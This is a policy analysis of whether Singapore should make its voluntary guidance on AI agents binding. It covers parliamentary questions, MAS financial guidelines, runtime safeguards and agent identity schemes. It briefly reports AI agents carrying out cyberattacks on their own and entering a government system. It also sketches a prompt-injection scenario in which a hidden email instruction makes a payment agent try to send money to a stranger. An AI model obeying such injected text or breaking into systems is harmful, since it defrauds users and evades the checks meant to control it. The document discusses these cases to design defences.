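Singapore's government has not ruled out binding rules for AI agents, and in its updated national AI strategy it promises to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". Since October 2025, MPs from both the governing party and the opposition have asked when agents would need such rules, and ministers have given neither a date nor a threshold. Some of the voluntary advice is already gaining force in other ways, most visibly in banking.

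### What MPs asked

| Date | Question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | Andre Low: how will the government regulate agents, and will it take new legal powers? | Existing laws and guidelines apply, and a review is under way |
| 6 May 2026 | Sylvia Lim: what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards? | The ministry will monitor agents and adjust the framework |
| 7 July 2026 | Alex Yeo: which risk thresholds would justify regulation, and will human oversight become compulsory? | General criteria, but no thresholds |
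| 5 August 2026 | Cai Yinzhou: what standard of care applies, and will high-consequence uses face mandatory rules? | See the July reply |
| 6 and 7 October 2026 | Several MPs: how well can Singapore withstand attacks by agents? | Existing rules apply, and a review is under way |
| 4 November 2026 | Tin Pei Ling: should Singapore have a national registry of agents? | One may eventually be needed |

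In May, MDDI (2026) told Lim that agents and their safeguards were still evolving. It did not say what would make the guidance mandatory, but it did say that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. This statement creates no legal duty, but it is firmer than the agent framework, which mostly advises companies to consider where a person should approve an action.

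MDDI gave the fullest answer in July. It said the need for regulation depends on how an organisation uses the AI, what kind of harm could result, and whether existing measures deal with that harm effectively. If they do not, and officials can design a suitable response, the ministry said the government will introduce one promptly. Its example was the 2024 law against fabricated depictions of election candidates. That law dealt with one specific harm, and parliament had an election as its deadline. Agents can cause many kinds of harm, and parliament has no comparable deadline for deciding what to do about them.

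The criteria are sensible but hard to apply. Suppose an employer's AI recruitment agent unfairly rejects 50 people. The ministry has not indicated whether 50 is a large number, whether a lost interview is a serious harm, or who decides that existing law has failed. The condition about designing a response could also leave a well-documented harm unregulated for years while officials look for a remedy. Yeo also asked about compulsory human oversight of automated employment decisions, and the reply did not give a yes or no.

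Officials also need to know how often agents fail before they can judge whether existing measures work. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state at MDDI, said in October that regulation already includes incident reporting, according to Elysia Tan of The Business Times. Such reporting is more likely to cover cyberattacks and data breaches than an agent ranking a job applicant too low. The agent framework has no provision for reports to the government.

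In August, MDDI (2026) answered Cai by referring him to the July reply, which described the controls companies should have, in proportion to an agent's risks and autonomy, but did not specify a legal standard of care. On the same day, Lee Hui Ying asked about reports that OpenAI's models had carried out cyberattacks on their own. MDDI (2026) referred her to a speech from 5 May, more than two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to MDDI's transcript, the speech referred companies to the Cyber Security Agency's addendum on agents for advice on their own use of AI. That addendum is also voluntary.

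### Patience or delay?

In October 2025, MDDI (2025) told Low that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems" to account for agents' greater autonomy. Almost exactly a year later, after an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system, Tan Kiat How repeated this sentence to MPs, adding only the word "also". His remarks about data protection and trials in government agencies closely followed the 2025 answer too.

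A charitable reading is that the government is being deliberately patient. Officials often reuse approved wording, so a repeated sentence may only mean that the policy has not changed. Between the statements, IMDA wrote the agent framework, revised it after four months and was a week away from releasing the agent testing kit when Tan spoke. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was strengthening its frameworks as well as reviewing them.

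Another argument for waiting is that a law only Singapore had would add another test for companies to pass. Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore will take a proactive, practical and collaborative approach to agentic AI* reports that in October 2025 Josephine Teo called for governance frameworks that work across countries, so that companies could test an agent once and comply everywhere.

The less generous reading is that the review puts off a decision. It has no published scope, deadline or findings, so nobody can say it is late. The 2025 answer also listed the Workplace Fairness Act among the laws that cover AI risks, yet nine months later the ministry still called that Act "upcoming".

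It is fair to call the work on guidance patient, since the guidance changed a great deal in a year. That description is less convincing for binding law, which MPs kept asking about, because the government's public position barely moved. CNA reported that Teo said in October that officials were studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, which may be the start of a change. This would be more credible if there were a date for publishing the results.

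### Laws that already reach agents

An agent has no legal exemption, so a company that uses one must obey the same statutes as before. The ministry's replies name several.

| Law | What it could cover | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act | An agent that sends one applicant's file to another | A careless ranking that discloses nothing |
| Workplace Fairness Act, once in force | An employer whose agent discriminates when hiring | An arbitrary rejection that involves no discrimination |
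| Online Criminal Harms Act | Scams that criminals run with agents | An honest company's agent that makes a mistake |
| Election advertising law | Fabricated depictions of candidates | Almost everything else agents do |

Most of these laws address harmful results, whereas the agent framework mostly recommends precautions. If a recruitment agent sends 380 rejections without approval and none of them is discriminatory, the employer has ignored IMDA's advice but has probably broken no law. The framework might then matter only as evidence in a lawsuit.

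MDDI also mentioned the Broadcasting Act and an online safety bill in its answer to Low. He had asked about powers over what AI does as well as the content it produces, and the Act and the bill are more relevant to content.

### Buyers and gatekeepers

A customer can make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract. Singapore's government could do this on a large scale by buying only agents that keep proper logs, or whose suppliers have paid an accredited firm to test them. It seems to have no published procurement rule requiring suppliers to follow the agent framework. This is surprising, since such a rule would need no new statute and would bind only companies that wanted the government's business.

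Another route is to control what an agent can reach. On 6 November, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency issued joint advice on personal agents such as OpenClaw and Meta's Muse, which had reached Singapore ten days earlier. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that the agencies told people to keep agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts, and not to give them passwords or credit card details. They also advised users of Singpass, the national digital identity, to make passkeys their default and log in themselves. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device, which the owner usually unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN.

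Unlike the agent framework, this advice is for private users. It also warns that users may be liable for what their agents do, depending on the law and the circumstances. But it is only advice, and many people will ignore it because an agent without access to their accounts is less useful. Singpass could go further by refusing any login the person does not take part in. That would work even on people who had never read the advice and foreign developers who did not care about it.

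### Finance: guidance with a supervisor behind it

The clearest example of guidance gaining force comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. MAS issued its final guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026, the day Tan Kiat How told parliament that the review was continuing. They apply to all financial institutions and all kinds of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists agents among the systems covered. The law firm Hogan Lovells, describing the draft, gives banks, insurers, investment intermediaries and payment companies as examples of affected firms.

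The Monetary Authority of Singapore expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that institutions should manage those risks from an AI system's design to its retirement and pay attention to AI from suppliers, but can adjust the effort to the risk. A bank's agent that books meeting rooms therefore needs much less attention than one that approves loans.

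| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | MAS publishes a draft for consultation |
| 31 January 2026 | Consultation closes |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS publishes a practical handbook that 24 firms helped write |
| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the final guidelines |
| 2027 | MAS plans to consult on further guidance for agents |
| 7 October 2027 | Expectations on oversight and risk management start |
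| 7 October 2028 | Expectations on life-cycle controls and staff capability start |

Almost three years will pass between the draft and the last step, which is slow for soft law. That step covers the controls on individual systems, which matter most for agents. The draft proposed a 12-month transition, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), so institutions gained an extra year for these harder controls. The EU's binding duties for recruitment systems, though postponed, should start ten months before the transition ends.

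MAS guidelines are not law. Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, which discusses guidelines on subjects such as outsourcing, explains that breaching them is not a crime and brings no civil penalty. But how well an institution observes them can affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. A bank has good reason to care about that assessment because it depends on MAS for its licence and deals with its supervisors for years. IMDA has no comparable relationship with an ordinary employer that uses an agent.

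A bank can also break binding rules through an agent. Money-laundering rules, for example, apply no matter who or what prepares the paperwork. If an agent invented the source of a client's wealth and nobody checked, the bank could face a penalty under those rules, and its failure to follow the AI guidelines would make its defence harder.

The guidelines may have their widest effect through contracts. Institutions are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver even when another company built or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). A bank that buys an agent from an American supplier so has reason to demand logs, test results and notice of model changes. MAS does not supervise the supplier, but a buyer can write MAS's expectations into the contract. A large bank will find this easier than a small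 insurer, which may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

The 2027 consultation on agents may be harder than the first one. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that respondents to the first consultation strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. Such an approach is easy to support because it leaves each institution plenty of discretion. A specific rule, such as one that agents must never add a new payee without the customer's approval, would be a better test of the industry's support.

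### Checking an agent before it spends money

MAS is also working with industry on checks that could stop a transaction. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called for tighter controls on agents because their risks can "materialise at great speed" (The Business Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). About three weeks later, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It came out of BuildFin.ai, a MAS programme that supports responsible AI in finance (Lim, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026).

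SAFR compares an agent's proposed action with the agent's mandate and risk limits, and records it, before the agent carries it out. Firms have tested this in payments, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). MAS presents it as an answer to agents that act faster than people can practically supervise. Software can compare every payment with a limit, even when a human reviewer wouldn't have time to.

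On 19 November, MAS announced a companion project for agents that work for customers. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said many institutions have no terms or channels for such agents. He said some customers hand over their login details instead, and advised against doing so. Under the proposed "Know Your Agent" protocol, a bank would learn an agent's identity, whether it has authority to act, and what its mandate covers. The bank would then decide what to allow (Benicia Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*).

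MAS has not settled the design, but the protocol and the checkpoint could work together. For example, a customer authorises an agent to pay her electricity bill, up to S$300 a month. When the agent contacts the bank, the protocol confirms the agent's identity and that she appointed it for this task. The agent then reads an email with a hidden instruction and tries to send S$2,000 to a stranger. The checkpoint blocks the payment because she authorised neither the recipient nor the amount.

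The same checks would approve a S$290 payment to the right company for a bill the customer had already paid, because they compare an action with its limits and do not assess whether it makes sense. They would also fail if she had given the agent her password, because the bank would think it was dealing with her. The protocol therefore depends on banks making the official channel more convenient than sharing a password, or getting better at detecting agents that pretend to be customers.

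If Singapore's banks adopted the protocol, foreign developers would have to support it before their agents could use the official channel. This would give Singapore some influence without a large market or a statute. But Visa and Google are developing their own ways of identifying agents for online payments. If Singapore's protocol did not work with theirs, developers might decide that serving customers in Singapore was not worth the extra work.

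### Who the agent is and who answers for it

Outside finance, the debate has centred on identity. On 4 November, the MP Tin Pei Ling raised an adjournment motion, which let her speak on the subject at the end of a sitting and get a reply from the government. She argued that agents must be identifiable and accountable because they act on people's behalf, according to CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026). Her proposed registry would let others check an agent's identity and mandate.

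Jasmin Lau, replying for the government, said that confidence in agents depends on knowing who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it, AsiaOne reported. Each current project covers part of this. Because the projects are at an early stage, the third column of the table lists possible consequences of a failed check, none of which any agency has announced.

| Project | What it could confirm | What could happen if the check fails | What it would miss |
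|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's domain-name project with Google, Cloudflare, GoDaddy and Infoblox | Which organisation is behind an agent | A website refuses the agent | Whether a user authorised the action |
| MAS's Know Your Agent protocol | The agent's identity, authority and mandate | A bank refuses or limits a transaction | Agents that use a customer's password |
| GovTech's internal registry | Which officer is responsible for a public agency's agent | The agency disconnects the agent | All private companies |
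| Tin's national registry | Identity and mandate across sectors | Nothing, unless a law or a gatekeeper requires registration | Agents that nobody registers |

Email shows how the domain-name project might work. A company can publish a record under its domain name that lets other servers check whether a message came from it. A similar record could let a booking site check that an agent belongs to the company it claims to represent. The site would still have to decide how to handle agents without a record. If it turned them all away, it might lose customers, so the first sites to adopt the check would probably treat these agents with more suspicion instead.

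GovTech's registry covers the fewest agents but should be the easiest to enforce, because the government can order its own agencies to use it. It could also show what a national registry would cost and how often the entries go out of date. A company can start an agent in minutes and delete it an hour later, so a national registry might have to list the people and companies that run agents rather than the agents themselves.

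A voluntary national registry could become compulsory in practice. If Singpass and the banks accepted only registered agents, most developers who wanted Singaporean users would register even if no law required it. Lau supported the aims of Tin's proposal but preferred to build on emerging standards first, partly to avoid "walled gardens" in which agents work on only one company's platform.

Identifying an agent and its owner is also a limited safeguard. A registered recruitment agent with a named owner can still rank candidates unfairly. Its registration would help a rejected candidate find out whom to complain to, but would not prove that the ranking was unfair.

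### Should Singapore make some rules binding?

Neither the November advisory on personal agents nor the MAS protocol created a new legal duty, and the government seems to have announced no mandatory rules for agents by early December. There is a good case for mandatory rules in high-risk uses. Careful companies already follow much of IMDA's advice, but careless ones can ignore it, and their applicants, patients or customers suffer the harm. The ministry's reply to Lim also weakens the argument that nobody knows yet what to require. If organisations should never let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, parliament could require that review by law for a short list of decisions, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant.

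The main argument for waiting to make guidance mandatory is that a clear rule can still fail. If a law required a person to approve every rejection, that person might hurriedly click through 380 of them. Some advice also goes out of date quickly. A law that made companies monitor an agent's written reasoning, for instance, would already be getting less useful. Rules about access and responsibility would probably last longer, so uncertainty about agents is more a reason to choose rules carefully than to have none.

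A small country may also fear that a mandate would drive companies away. How many would leave depends largely on who has to comply. A foreign developer can withhold a product from Singapore and lose little revenue, but a hospital cannot treat its Singaporean patients from another country, and an employer that needs staff in Singapore has to hire there. Duties on the organisations that use agents are therefore less likely to drive companies away than duties on the developers of the underlying models, although a supplier may still leave if meeting its customers' new demands costs too much.

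Suppose a foreign supplier makes a profit of S$200,000 a year from AI recruitment agents in Singapore. If a separate Singaporean approval cost S$300,000 a year, the supplier would leave. It would stay if Singapore accepted the documents it must prepare for the EU from December 2027 and the remaining work cost S$20,000. Borrowing the EU's requirements would therefore reduce the risk of losing suppliers, but Singapore would be following Europe's norms instead of spreading its own. Local start-ups that sell nothing in Europe would also face the full cost of meeting those requirements.

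There is little direct evidence about how companies would react to a general AI mandate, since Singapore has never had one. The few hints are mildly encouraging. Singapore already requires Wi-Fi routers to carry the first level of its cybersecurity label, and there are no obvious reports of manufacturers leaving because of it. Banks stay despite binding rules and large penalties. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, 2026), in its response to the MAS draft, strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI while protecting consumers and financial stability. But it was responding to guidelines without legal penalties, and might have been less supportive of a statute.

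A duty to report serious failures would probably be the best first mandate. It would leave companies free to design their own controls, cost them little when nothing went wrong, and give the ministry the evidence that its July criteria require. But a company that must report failures has less reason to look for them. Parliament could reduce that problem by punishing concealment much more heavily than failure, and by letting MAS try the duty first with banks, which are used to reporting to a supervisor.
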